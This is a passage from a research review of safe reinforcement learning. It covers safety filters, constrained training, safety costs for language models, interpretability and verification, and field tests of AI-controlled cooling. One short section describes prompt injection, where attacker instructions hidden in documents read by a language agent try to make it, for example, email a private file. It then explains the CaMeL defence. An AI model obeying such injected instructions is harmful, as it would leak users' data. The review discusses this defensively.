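A prediction horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, gave the best compromise. With 50 steps, the predictions were harder to learn and too pessimistic on unfamiliar ground. The filter intervened more often, returns fell, and under strong pushes the robot sometimes completed fewer runs.

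### What a filter costs to build and run

The four systems put the work in different places.

| Study | What the designer supplies | Work at each decision | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | A barrier function and a simplified model of the motion | One formula, or nothing if the filter is removed | Needs a suitable barrier for each task |
| Ju and colleagues | A simulator that produces falls to learn from | One formula, after running the networks | Long horizons are hard to learn |
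| Goodall | A backup controller and its certified set | A chain of predictions | Demanding above about 20 state variables |
| Pranger and Könighofer | A finite model of the risks | Looking up stored risks | Small state spaces |

Many filters solve an optimisation problem at every step. Yang and colleagues and Ju and colleagues avoid this computation by using a single linear constraint, which lets them calculate the solution with a formula. Yang and colleagues' humanoid policy runs 50 times a second, so the policy and any filter must together finish each step within 20 milliseconds.

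Goodall measured much longer times. Selecting an action for the cart took 0.75 seconds with a recovery horizon of five steps and 6.5 seconds with 100. If these are times for single decisions, even the shorter one is about 37 times as long as the humanoid can allow. Checking safety by simulating many random futures would be slower still. To show with 99% confidence that the risk at one step is below 0.01%, the shield would need about 46,000 simulated futures without a failure. Simulating only 5,000 with a horizon of 100 steps already took 116 seconds.

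Even a low risk per step adds up over a long episode. On Hopper, Goodall allowed a 0.01% chance of failure at each of 1,000 steps, so the theory guarantees only a 90% chance of staying safe for the whole episode. Measured safety was better, but a designer who wants a stronger guarantee has to set a stricter limit, which can make the shield intervene more.

The main difficulty with shields computed from finite models is the human effort they require. The designer has to describe the environment in a specialised modelling language, leave out whatever doesn't affect safety, and write a translation from the agent's observations to the model's states. Pranger and Könighofer automated this for their own grid worlds, but they still call building a faithful model of other environments a formidable challenge. Their tool also lists every state explicitly, which restricts it to small problems.

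### What intervention rates reveal

The intervention rate is the share of steps at which the filter changes the policy's action. Failure rates alone can hide large differences between policies when the filter is on. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, the two policies trained with a filter succeeded in 98.8% and 99.0% of runs with the filter on, but in 38.7% and 92.7% with it off.

How often a policy needs correction matters when the filter is imperfect. Suppose that late sensor readings make a filter miss one needed correction in 10,000, and that every miss causes an accident. A policy that needs one correction per 1,000-step episode then has an accident in 0.01% of episodes, while a policy that needs a correction at every step has an accident in about 9.5%. In a simulator where the filter never misses, both policies have an accident rate of zero.

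A high rate can also explain a low return, as it does on Hopper. Training the policy for longer there would not have helped as long as the backup controller could certify so little.

Intervention rates are easy to misread, however. A cautious filter also corrects safe actions, so the rates of two policies are comparable only if both use the same filter. A correction from 1.01 to 1 m/s counts the same as one from 2 m/s to a standstill, so the average size of the corrections is also worth reporting. A rate near zero is reassuring only if the filter can detect the danger. Running the policy in simulation without the filter measures its dependence on the filter more directly, by counting the failures that the filter had been preventing.

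## Experiments on agents that must handle many tasks

Most of the methods described so far assume that the designer knows the task before training starts. The parcel robot's cost signal counts close passes to people, so if its owner later asks it to restock shelves, the signal doesn't register a carton falling on someone. A safe set for braking is wrong once the robot carries a heavier load, and an uncertainty set of dry and waxed floors leaves out the ramps of a new building. A designer who wants a general agent must therefore also find a way to carry the safety limits over to new tasks.

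A new task can also force an agent to risk harm to find out what is dangerous. Suppose a corridor has ten closed doors, with the goal behind one and a hazard behind another. An agent that opens doors in random order has a 50% chance of opening the hazardous door before it finds the goal. If each hazard adds one unit of cost, the agent's expected cost in the first episode is 0.5, however well it was trained. In later episodes it can go straight to the goal. If the cost limit were zero from the start, the agent could not open any door.

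### Adapting without retraining

Some agents can adapt to a new task without changing their weights. One example is in-context reinforcement learning, where a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) chooses its next action based on the record of its own earlier attempts. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) studied how well this works when every task has a cost budget.

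They first wrote a teacher for each environment. This program searches for the hidden task while its budget allows, then does the task as well as it can with what remains. A transformer called Safe AD learns to imitate the teacher's records and receives the remaining budget as an input. A second version, A-Lag, also predicts the immediate cost ĉ(a) of each action and uses it to adjust the policy π during use:

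π_λ(a) ∝ π(a) exp(−λĉ(a))

The multiplier λ starts at zero and follows the same update rule as in constrained training, but is updated between episodes, after training has ended. If two actions would otherwise be equally likely and have predicted costs of 1 and 0, λ = 1 lowers the probability of the first from 50% to 27%. The predictor looks only one step ahead, so it can't detect when a turn that is harmless at first leads into a hazard later.

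The tests used five environments. In DarkRoom, the agent searches a grid for a hidden goal among 50 hidden obstacles. PointGoal and CarGoal are driving tasks in which hazards stay invisible until the robot touches them, and HalfCheetah and Ant are running tasks with a hidden speed limit. In DarkRoom and the driving tasks, goals and obstacles lay mostly near the centre during training and near the edge in the tests. The table shows results on unseen tasks with varying budgets. For the driving tasks, the return is the share of episodes in which the robot reached the goal.

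| Environment | Return, Safe AD | Return, A-Lag | Over budget, Safe AD | Over budget, A-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | 0.894 | 0.832 | 22.9% | 18.0% |
| PointGoal | 0.173 | 0.164 | 13.9% | 13.7% |
| CarGoal | 0.489 | 0.461 | 20.7% | 16.4% |
| HalfCheetah | 206.7 | 218.5 | 12.3% | 15.8% |
| Ant | 350.9 | 286.4 | 35.6% | 18.4% |

A-Lag had a lower average cost than Safe AD in all five environments, but it did not both exceed its budget less often and get a higher return in any of them. It therefore seems to move along the trade-off between safety and performance rather than reduce it. The multiplier λ explains little of even the large difference in Ant. With λ held at zero, A-Lag already exceeded its budget in only 21.0% of episodes there and had a return of 289.0. Its policy has the same training objective as Safe AD's, so most of that gap probably reflects chance differences between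 training runs.

The violation rate also doesn't measure how far an agent exceeds its budget. In Ant, A-Lag exceeded its budget about half as often as Safe AD, but by 12 units on average instead of 6, so the average excess per episode was about the same. A low rate can even be a sign that the agent is failing at its task. Of the methods Kwon and colleagues tested in DarkRoom, the older constrained decision transformer exceeded its budget least often, in 10.8% of episodes, but it almost never found the goal.

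More varied training data helped more than the multiplier did. Kwon and colleagues compared training on teacher records made under many budgets with training on records made only under the largest one. In DarkRoom, the varied records raised Safe AD's return by 0.167 and lowered its violation rate by 8.5 percentage points. A-Lag also improved on both measures. Each comparison used the same algorithm, so the change in data moved the frontier outward in DarkRoom, although part of the gain may come from practising with the smaller budgets used in the tests. In the two driving tasks, varied budgets nearly doubled the return, but in PointGoal they also raised the cost.

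Improving the driving controller may be another way to raise safety and return together, judging by the teachers' records. In CarGoal, the teacher exceeded its budget in 33.4% of episodes with a half-trained controller and in 12.7% with a better one, which also earned a higher return. An agent that steers badly has avoidable accidents, and preventing them doesn't reduce its reward.

Chehade, Bedi and colleagues (2026), in *TRAM*, keep a library of trained policies and let the owner name the risk only at deployment. For example, the owner might mark part of a room as forbidden. For each policy j in the library, TRAM scores an action by

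Q_j(s, a) − c × ρ_j

where Q_j is the return expected from that action if policy j then continues, ρ_j is the risk of policy j under the new specification, and c sets how much risk matters. Suppose one policy offers a return of 10 at a risk of 0.3 and another offers 8 at a risk of 0.1. The robot follows the first while c is below 10 and the second above that. It repeats the comparison at every step, so it may switch policies halfway. The resulting path can be riskier than either policy would be alone, and Chehade and colleagues state that the rule doesn't certify the combined behaviour.

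In a simulated task with a two-joint arm and a danger zone added after training, TRAM cut the failure rate from 85% to 26% compared with reusing the same policies for reward alone, though the arm ended slightly further from its goal. In a separate navigation test, TRAM was compared with a constrained policy trained on the new task for about 40 minutes. The retrained policy reached the goal in 99.7% of episodes but hit the forbidden area in 24%, above the 10% target. TRAM's safest setting hit the area in 8.6% of episodes but reached the goal in only 10%.

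Neither of these two results dominates the other, but a simple mixture dominates TRAM's safest setting. If the owner runs the retrained policy in one episode out of ten and leaves the robot parked outside the forbidden area in the rest, the robot reaches the goal in about 10% of episodes and hits the area in 2.4%. At its safest setting, TRAM therefore saves training time but doesn't improve the trade-off.

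Designers can also cover a long task by chaining specialised agents. A drone might use one agent to fly from the first room to the second and another to reach the third. *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (Shabadi and Alur, 2025) defines a chain's loss as the largest loss of any agent in it. The aim is to minimise the threshold that this loss exceeds in only a small fraction of runs, such as 5%. With 20 choices between two routes, there are over a million chains, too many to test one by one. The paper's algorithm divides the 5% among the agents, perhaps 4% for a cluttered room and 1% for an empty one. The chance that any agent's loss exceeds its own threshold is then at most 5%, and the algorithm can build a good chain one agent at a time.

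Their proof that the result is nearly optimal assumes that the agents' losses are independent. A gust of wind that affects every room would break this assumption, though in their experiments the algorithm tolerated moderate correlation. The method can find the best chain in a library of existing agents, but it can't improve the agents.

### Learning new tasks without forgetting old limits

An agent that keeps training after deployment can adapt further than one with fixed weights, but it may lose what it learned before. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, give the example of a Mars rover whose parts wear out and which sometimes returns to familiar terrain. They write the problem as maximising the return on the current task under two kinds of condition:

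1. On every earlier task, the return must stay within ε of the best the agent achieved there.
2. On every task so far, including the current one, the expected cost must stay within that task's budget.

If each task has one cost, an agent learning its third task has to meet two conditions on return and three on cost. As with the delivery routes, whether these conditions conflict depends partly on what the agent can observe. If a parcel robot can't tell waxed floors from dry ones, the cost limit for waxed floors forces it to brake early everywhere, and it will fail the condition on its return from the old task when ε is small.

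Coursey and colleagues built three simulated benchmarks in which the agent is told when the task changes, so most of the difficulty comes from learning. In the first, a running robot must always stay below 3.2 m/s as it loses its front or back leg and later gets it back, with a change every million steps. The second does the same with a crawling robot. In the third, a robot arm learns a series of jobs without tipping over a coffee mug.

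The experiments covered methods from safe reinforcement learning, methods against forgetting, and combinations of the two. Existing methods generally failed to keep the agent safe while also helping it remember earlier tasks. Elastic weight consolidation, a standard remedy for forgetting, penalises changes to the network weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. The conflict may arise because it protects those weights regardless of what they encode. If strong leg movements keep a damaged robot within the speed limit but make a repaired one run too fast, preserving them helps on the first task and breaks the limit on the second.

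Coursey and colleagues also developed two variants of this remedy that take costs into account, but these only partly eased the conflict. The tests are also easier than many real deployments, since the safety limits apply only on average and the agent doesn't have to detect the damage itself.

### Robots that follow written instructions

Vision-language-action models aim for broader generality. They turn camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate" into motor commands. Nobody can write a cost function for every instruction and every arrangement of objects, so *SafeDojo* (2026) learns the cost from images. It also trains the robot inside a world model, a network that predicts the video that would follow from a sequence of actions, so the robot doesn't need to collide with real objects to learn to avoid them.

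Each round of training has five steps:

1. The policy proposes 16 sequences of actions for the same image and instruction.
2. The world model predicts what the camera would see during each one.
3. One network scores the predicted images for success, and another estimates the probability of a collision at each step.
4. The algorithm averages the success scores over the whole sequence, but averages the collision probabilities over the 16 riskiest steps only, so that a brief danger still counts.
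5. It updates the policy to favour the better sequences, and updates a Lagrange multiplier η in the usual way.

To compare the 16 sequences, *SafeDojo* normalises reward r and cost c separately:

advantage = (r − mean of r)/(spread of r) − η × (c − mean of c)/(spread of c)

Reward shaping, the usual alternative, computes r − λc with a fixed λ and then normalises the result, so the influence of the cost depends on how much it varies. If rewards have a spread of 0.3 and costs a spread of 0.03, a λ of 1 gives safety only a tenth of the weight of success. Normalising rewards and costs separately removes this dependence, but it can also train the policy on cost differences that hardly matter. In a group of two, costs of 0.01 and 0.02 produce the same difference in advantage as costs of 0.1 and 0.9.

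The main tests used 16 simulated tasks in which a robot arm has to move objects around obstacles. The table shows averages for *SafeDojo* and four of the other methods. All the columns are percentages of episodes, and only the last one uses obstacle layouts that did not appear in training.

| Method | Approach | Completed | No collision | Completed without collision | Same, new layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
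| PPO | Reward only | 54.1 | 61.4 | 39.9 | 43.3 |
| WMPO | World model, reward only | 60.6 | 64.4 | 44.9 | 46.1 |
| SafeVLA | Cost limit, no world model | 54.3 | 71.3 | 45.0 | 49.5 |
| AEGIS | Safety filter | 32.4 | 81.5 | 28.5 | 30.5 |
| *SafeDojo* | World model and cost limit | 64.5 | 72.8 | 53.3 | 49.6 |

The filter avoided the most collisions but completed the fewest tasks. It works on a policy that never trained with it, and it needs precise measurements of the scene, which are hard to get from a camera. On the familiar layouts, *SafeDojo* beat the other three methods on both completion and collisions, which is what an outward move of the frontier should look like. The world model alone raised safe completion by 5.0 percentage points over PPO, the cost limit alone by 5.1, and both together by 13.4. (The four methods differ in other ways too, so this is only roughly a test of two ingredients.)

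On the new layouts, the advantage over SafeVLA shrank to 0.1 points, and SafeVLA avoided collisions slightly more often, in 75.9% of episodes against 73.8%. Adding a world model to a cost limit therefore helped where the agent had trained, but these results give little sign that it improved the trade-off elsewhere.

Tuning had a larger effect than the choice of method. On one task, *SafeDojo* completed 38% of episodes without a collision when η started at 0.1, 58% at 0.2 and 26% at 0.6. The researchers used 0.2 for the main results, and this task is one of the 16 in the table. They didn't test reward shaping with a jointly normalised score. The closest comparison, on the same task, kept η fixed at 0.3 instead of adapting it from that value. This raised completion from 60% to 68% and lowered safe completion from 48% to 46%, a small shift from safety towards performance.

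The results on real robot arms are stronger. Over five tasks with ten trials each, *SafeDojo* completed 35 of 50 trials without touching the obstacle, compared with 18 for SafeVLA and 8 for the filter. However, *SafeDojo* trains a separate version of the policy for each task, so the policies are less general than the name of the model type suggests. Training each version took 32 large graphics processors, plus eight for the world model.

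### The safety tax on language models

The constrained MDP applies to language models almost unchanged, with the text so far as the state and the next word or part of a word as the action. In 2023, Josef Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF, in which human annotators compare pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements, and used a Lagrange multiplier to balance the two. They also tried fixed penalties of several sizes and reported that none did as well on both aims. These trials traced part of the frontier between helpfulness and harmlessness for the fixed-penalty method, and few of the studies on robots have done the same.

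Researchers still disagree about whether safety training makes a model less capable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) traces the question back to image classifiers, which lost accuracy when researchers trained them to withstand deliberately altered pictures. It also cites a study by Lin and colleagues in which training on human feedback made language models worse at translation and reading comprehension. The survey defines the "safety tax" as the loss of general performance that safety training inevitably causes, which assumes that such a loss always occurs. *SAVeR²* (2026), a method for training reasoning models, defines the tax more neutrally as the drop in reasoning score after safety training, or zero if the score does not fall.

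The term comes from *Safety Tax*, in which Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied three models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. One dataset had short, fixed reasoning before each refusal, and the other, SafeChain, had long reasoning. In the table, the first number is accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the second is the percentage of harmful questions that the model answered harmfully.

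| Model | Before | After short refusals | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6 / 60.4 | 35.4 / 0.8 | 51.5 / 30.8 |
| DeepSeek32B | 55.6 / 50.7 | 40.4 / 6.3 | 54.6 / 42.1 |
| LIMO32B | 49.5 / 29.5 | 34.9 / 1.2 | 41.4 / 30.5 |

Training on short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered accuracy by 15 to 23 percentage points. The first and third models fell below the 40.4% that their shared base model had scored before any reasoning training. The likely reason is that the data contained only harmful questions with brief reasoning, so the models learned to reason briefly about everything. SafeChain reduced accuracy less but also improved safety less. Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable with this order of training.

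In the last row of the table, LIMO32B was eight points less accurate and slightly more harmful after SafeChain training than before. The model didn't become safer, so the lost accuracy can't be the result of a trade-off with safety. The training recipe was poor for this model and left it inside the frontier. Huang and colleagues tested two datasets with a single set of training settings, which gives two results per model. The SafeChain paper had earlier reported that the dataset improved safety and some reasoning scores together. All three models share one base model from before 2025, so the size of the loss may differ in newer models.

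The safety measure also deserves some caution. Huang and colleagues include a request for a Spanish swear word among their printed examples of harmful requests. Refusing it improves a model's safety score, but few users would feel safer as a result.

Later work has focused on the training data. The least damage in the table came from training DeepSeek32B on SafeChain, whose reasoning originally came from a related DeepSeek model. Huang and colleagues suspected that safety data does less harm when it resembles the model's own writing. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests this idea by rewriting existing safety data to match the style of the model being trained. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the original data, this raised average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% for the short refusals and 21.2% for another dataset, while safety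 stayed at a similar level. Models also lost more reasoning ability the further the data was from their own style.

This achieves a better trade-off than ordinary fine-tuning without a new objective. The gains are measured against a damaged model rather than the original, so they don't show that the loss has disappeared. *SAVeR²* aims to avoid the loss altogether. It first teaches the model to reason about safety, then selects questions of moderate difficulty, and finally uses reinforcement learning with several rewards that a program can check.

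In 2025, OpenAI tried to improve safety and helpfulness together by changing the training reward. A model trained to refuse has to classify each question as acceptable or not, which works badly when the same question could come from a student or an attacker. OpenAI's safe-completion training scores the answer instead, multiplying its helpfulness score by its safety score. Suppose a full answer scores 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, a refusal scores 0.1 and 1.0, and a general explanation without dangerous details scores 0.6 and 1.0. Their rewards are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the explanation. In its own comparison with refusal training, OpenAI reported more helpful answers and fewer serious failures. If this result holds up, the method reduced the trade-off by using a type of answer that refusal training had left out.

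### A language agent behind a filter

A further problem for language-model agents that can send email or move files is that the text they read may contain an attacker's instructions. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues described in 2025, addresses this through the design of the system around the model, without changing the model's training. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads the untrusted documents but can't use any tools. A separate interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks any action that breaks a written policy, such as sending a private file to an address found in a stranger's email.

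On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with a guarantee that its policies held, while the same kind of agent without protection completed 84%. This compares one setting of each agent, so it doesn't show the full trade-off between safety and performance. The guarantee is also only as good as the policies that people write. Part of the loss follows from the design, because this kind of filter is hardest to apply to the most open-ended requests. For example, if a user asks the agent to do whatever a certain email says, the first model can't plan the work because it has no access to the email.

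## Whether people can understand and check a combined agent

Hosni and Asuai name interpretability as a third problem for hybrids, alongside computation and convergence. The word covers at least three abilities. The first is reading the whole policy and predicting what the agent will do in any situation. The second is explaining one decision, such as why the parcel robot stopped in an aisle this morning. The third is verifying a property, which means proving that a rule holds in every state, for example that the robot never exceeds 1 m/s within two metres of a person.

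People may be able to read an agent's whole policy, follow a single decision or prove that the agent is safe, and an agent can allow one of these without the others. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the state, and each path through it ends at a leaf, which gives an action. A balanced tree with 1,000 leaves takes a long time to read, but following any single decision takes only about ten questions. Engineers can also prove that a filter prevents collisions even when nobody can explain why the policy whose actions it checks turned left.

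Hybrids may be harder to understand than a plain policy. When one network serves several aims, a cautious action could come from the risk measure, the constraint or the imagined opponent. With a filter, the robot may carry out an action that its policy didn't choose. But hybrids have some parts that are easier to interpret than a plain policy, such as the Lagrange multiplier.

### Reading a multiplier as a price

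Suppose the parcel robot could drive through a gap between two people. An action's advantage is how much it changes the expected total compared with the policy's usual behaviour. Here the reward advantage is 2 parcels, the cost advantage is 0.5 close passes, and the multiplier is 6. The combined score is

2 − 6 × 0.5 = −1

so training discourages the robot from taking the gap. The break-even price is 2/0.5 = 4 parcels per close pass, and at any price below 4 the robot would have gone through. The owner can judge whether 6 is a sensible price without knowing anything about neural networks. In this respect, the constraint makes the decision easier to explain.

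Adding robustness makes the robot's decision harder to explain. Suppose the cost advantage is 0.5 on the worst floor in the uncertainty set, which is waxed, and 0.3 on a dry floor. The score on the dry floor is 2 − 6 × 0.3 = 0.2, so a robot trained only for dry floors would take the gap. The robust robot stays back because it weights cost by 6 and assumes the floor is waxed, and removing either the weight or the assumption would change its decision. An engineer can show this only by keeping separate estimates of reward and cost for each floor. Adding a risk measure gives eight combinations to check, because each of the three parts can be included or left out.

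This reading has limits even without robustness. A trained policy usually outputs an action without computing the score, so the score describes what training encouraged and may not match what the policy does in every state. The multiplier may also still be changing when training stops, and at a value of 3, the same gap would score 0.5.

The estimates can be wrong too. At a price of 6, the decision depends on whether the cost advantage is above or below one third. Jang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *EigenSafe*, argue that learned safety scores often don't correspond to the actual probability of staying safe, so a score of 0.4 need not mean twice the safety of 0.2. They instead approximate the probability of surviving t steps from state s by

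c × φ(s) × γᵗ

where c is a constant, γ rates the agent as a whole, and φ(s) rates the state. If φ is twice as high in one state as in another, the long-run chance of survival is also about twice as high. Such a rating can cover a policy and its filter together, because it depends only on how the whole system behaves. It doesn't show which of the two produced an action.

### Explaining what a filter did

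Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a driving agent that blends the policy's action a with a shield's action ã:

executed action = (1 − w)a + wã

The weight w grows with the estimated risk. If the policy's steering command is 0.4 to the right, the shield's is 0.2 to the left, and w is one half, the car steers 0.1 to the right, which matches neither command.

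The agent logs the active shield, its weight and the warning sign that contributed most to the risk estimate. The three possible signs are a gap between the planned and actual path, a short time to collision, and unusual laser scanner readings. An operator can reconstruct each action from the log and calculate intervention rates. But if two signs contribute 0.30 and 0.28, the log records only the first as dominant. The agent also picks the shield partly at random while it learns which one works best, so the shield doesn't always match the dominant sign.

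A shield computed from a finite model can give a fuller explanation. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, generate three trees for such a shield. Suppose a car is four metres from an obstacle and the driver wants to know why it may not keep its speed:

1. The first tree classifies the situation as critical, because the distance is between three and ten metres. Some actions are therefore too risky.
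2. The second tree shows that only braking is safe, because the distance is below five metres.
3. The third tree shows the consequences of keeping the speed. The car would move two metres closer, and even braking would then end in a collision.

In a simulation of a three-lane motorway, the shield was a lookup table of size 232,216. A single decision tree for the whole shield had 555 nodes. With the split into levels, the first tree had 57 nodes and the second had 45 on average. The first tree still classifies every state exactly as the shield does.

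These trees explain only the shield. If the shield allows both braking and changing lanes, the trees don't show why the policy changed lanes. They also rely on questions about well-chosen quantities, such as the distance to the nearest car, which the designer may have to supply. Rieder and colleagues measured how understandable the trees are by counting their nodes, and left a test with users to future work.

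Another option is feature attribution, which estimates how much each input contributed to a decision. *SafeRL-Lite* (2025) provides it for agents with a safety layer and demonstrates it on the task of balancing a pole on a cart. Attribution can show that the pole's angle mattered, but an engineer has to check separately whether the safety layer changed the action afterwards.

### Replacing the network with a tree

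Researchers can make a whole policy readable by distilling it, or training a simpler policy to imitate the network. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) produced about 40,000 such policies, including trees, linear formulas and small networks. They rewrote the policies as plain step-by-step programs, then estimated the effort of following one decision by the time taken to compute one action, and the effort of reading the whole policy by the program's size.

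Trees were simpler than networks by the first measure, but small networks could be simpler by the second. No type of policy gave the best trade-off between simplicity and return on every task. A small network did best on a lunar landing task, and a tree did best on Pong. On another video game, with 180 state variables, none of the distilled policies reached the target score.

The number of state variables was the best predictor of how simple a good policy could be. Some hybrids add state variables, such as the reward so far when optimizing CVaR or the remaining budget when enforcing a constraint. Adding one or two should matter little in a task with 180 variables but could make a noticeable difference in a task with four.

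*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) measures how much return the simpler policy loses. The table compares trained networks with trees of up to 1,024 leaves.

| Task | Return, network | Return, tree |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| Pole on a cart | 500 | 488 |
| Lunar landing | 149 | 233 |
| Running robot (HalfCheetah) | 8,898 | 5,023 |
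| Walking robot (Walker2d) | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The trees lost 44% of the return on the running task and 54% on the walking task, but little or nothing on the other three. However, 1,024 leaves are too many for most people to follow, so Ringer and Tokic prune the trees. They delete the least-used branches, run the policy again, and restore the branches if the average reward falls too far. Six leaves were enough for the cart task. On a version of the landing task with continuous controls, the return fell from 236.5 with 1,024 leaves to 206.4 with 32.

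This kind of pruning is risky for a safe agent, because the least-used branches may be the ones that handle emergencies. Suppose a branch is needed once in 1,000 episodes, when it prevents a loss of 100 points. Deleting that branch lowers the mean return by only 0.1 points. On the landing task, returns varied between episodes with a standard deviation of about 95, so the check would almost certainly miss a drop this small. Ringer and Tokic did not test agents with safety limits. A designer who prunes such an agent would need to check rare dangerous states separately.

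The network can also choose the actions while the tree serves only to explain them, as in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025). This preserves the return, but the explanation is wrong wherever the tree and the network disagree.

### What a computer can prove

Kohler and colleagues also measured how long it takes to verify properties of small networks. A typical question is whether a lunar lander would ever thrust downwards when close to the ground. Verification time rose steeply with network size. They note that nobody has solved the problem of choosing questions that cover all the risks.

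Combining objectives in training doesn't have to make verification harder. The extra critics and opponents are only needed during training, so the final policy can be as small as one trained without them. A filter can make verification much easier, because the proof only has to cover the filter. The policy can then be any size, and retraining it doesn't invalidate the proof.

However, the filter may itself contain a neural network. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) verifies learned barrier functions, which mark the edge of the safe set. Verification requires proving that the set contains no unsafe states and that some permitted action always keeps the system inside it. The method divides the state space into small regions and computes linear upper and lower bounds on the network and the dynamics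 in each one. If the bounds are too loose to prove or disprove these conditions in a region, the method splits that region in two and tries again.

The new method verified a network with two layers of 64 units in 1.7 seconds on the easiest benchmark, compared with 635 seconds for an established solver. The solver ran out of time on two other benchmarks, including one with a larger network that the new method verified in 145 seconds. But the new method needed 36 minutes and about three million regions for the hardest benchmark, whose network also had two layers of 64 units.

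The systems in these tests had at most four state variables. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of variables, as with reachability grids, so the method may be impractical for a walking robot with dozens of variables. *Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) reports that the last stage of certifying one small network took 8.76 seconds. It also tested networks with larger inputs, but these had only ten hidden units and did not come from any control problem. There is therefore good evidence for simple systems, but much less for complex robots, that a small filter can be verified when a large policy cannot.

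### What people understood

*xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2024) tested understanding directly with 270 participants, who watched videos of a simulated agent that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles while an attacker sometimes forced it to take bad actions. Two of the three protected agents, AdvExRL and RRL-MF, had a separate safety policy that took over when the estimated risk was high. The third, SQRL, learned the task and safety together.

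Participants saw estimates of reward and risk for single states, a graph of the agent's overall behaviour, or both. They then answered three questions about what the agent would do, why, and whether it would succeed. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Agent | Estimates | Graph | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvExRL, separate safety policy | 74.4 | 80.0 | 81.1 |
| RRL-MF, separate safety policy | 68.8 | 40.2 | 78.9 |
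| SQRL, trained jointly | 63.3 | 73.3 | 72.2 |

The figure of 40.2 is probably an error, because Shefin and colleagues report an average of 73.7% for the graph alone, which would require about 68% for RRL-MF.

There is only weak evidence for Shefin and colleagues' conclusion that agents with a separate safety policy are easier to understand. Each condition had only 30 participants, so AdvExRL's nine-point lead over SQRL in the last column could easily be due to chance. AdvExRL was also the safest agent under attack, which makes it easier to predict whether it will succeed. When participants who had seen only the estimates had to pick the safer of two agents, 40% chose AdvExRL over the unprotected agent, below the 50% expected from guessing.

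The study also roughly compares agents with and without a safety component. With both kinds of explanation, participants correctly answered 77.4% of questions about the protected agents and 60.4% about the unprotected one under attack. This suggests that a safety component can make behaviour easier to understand, but the attacker controlled some of the unprotected agent's actions, which would make any agent confusing. A test without participants gave the opposite result. The graph correctly predicted 63% of the unprotected agent's actions when there was no attack, but only 32% to 34% of the protected agents' actions.

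No known study properly compares a hybrid with its own components on any of the three abilities. Like a test of performance, such a study would need four versions of the agent, one with neither component, two with one component each, and one with both. The four versions should have networks of the same size and similar success and accident rates, since a reliable agent is easier to predict. Participants would get the same kind of explanation for each version, predict its next action and identify the reason for it.

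The experimenters would also need to know the true reason for each action. If the agent has a filter, they can switch it off and see whether the action changes. If the agent combines objectives, they can recalculate the decision without each ingredient in turn, as with the dry floor above, and count an ingredient as a reason if removing it changes the decision. They would need about 290 independent answers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 70% and 80% correct answers. Shefin and colleagues had 90 per condition, which may not have been independent because each person gave three. Engineers could test verification separately by measuring how long it takes to prove the same property for each of the four versions.

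## Field tests and deployed systems

A field test can show that a whole hybrid system works with real sensors, weather and people, and how often it fails. It rarely shows which component is responsible for the results. That would require an ablation, a test with one component removed, and operators of real equipment almost never do this because few would run a data centre or a driverless car without its safeguards. Besides the robot tests of SPiDR and CBF-RL, field evidence comes from cooling systems, driverless cars, a test aircraft and, more recently, language-model agents.

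### Cooling data centres and buildings

Google first used neural networks to recommend cooling settings to its data-centre operators, and in 2016 it reported savings of up to 40%. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that other researchers criticised this figure as not peer reviewed or reproducible. Google later let the system control the cooling directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes eight safeguards for the system.

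Every five minutes, neural networks predict how possible actions would affect future energy use. The system drops actions whose predicted effects are too uncertain, checks the rest against the operators' limits, and sends the best one to the data centre, where a local controller checks it again. Software also monitors the plant and its connection to the cloud. If the system breaks a limit, control passes smoothly to a neutral state, and operators can switch back to the older rules at any time.

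The data centres used 12% less energy per unit of cooling at launch than they had in the past, and about 30% less nine months later. Because this comparison is with past performance, other changes at the data centres could explain part of the improvement.

Researchers disagree on whether this system counts as reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) excludes it for lack of a public primary source that rules out predictive control, a method that also forecasts the effects of actions and picks the best one. The survey does count a later experiment at two commercial sites, reported in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022). That paper describes its core algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres.

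One of their sites was a university campus, and the other was a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. At each site, the agent controlled the chiller plant, which cools the water that in turn cools the air. It made a decision every five minutes:

1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that respected the fixed limits on actions, of which there were 59.
2. A group of neural networks predicted the energy use of each combination, along with 24 quantities that had to stay within limits.
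3. The agent discarded every combination for which the mean prediction plus α times the networks' disagreement exceeded a limit.
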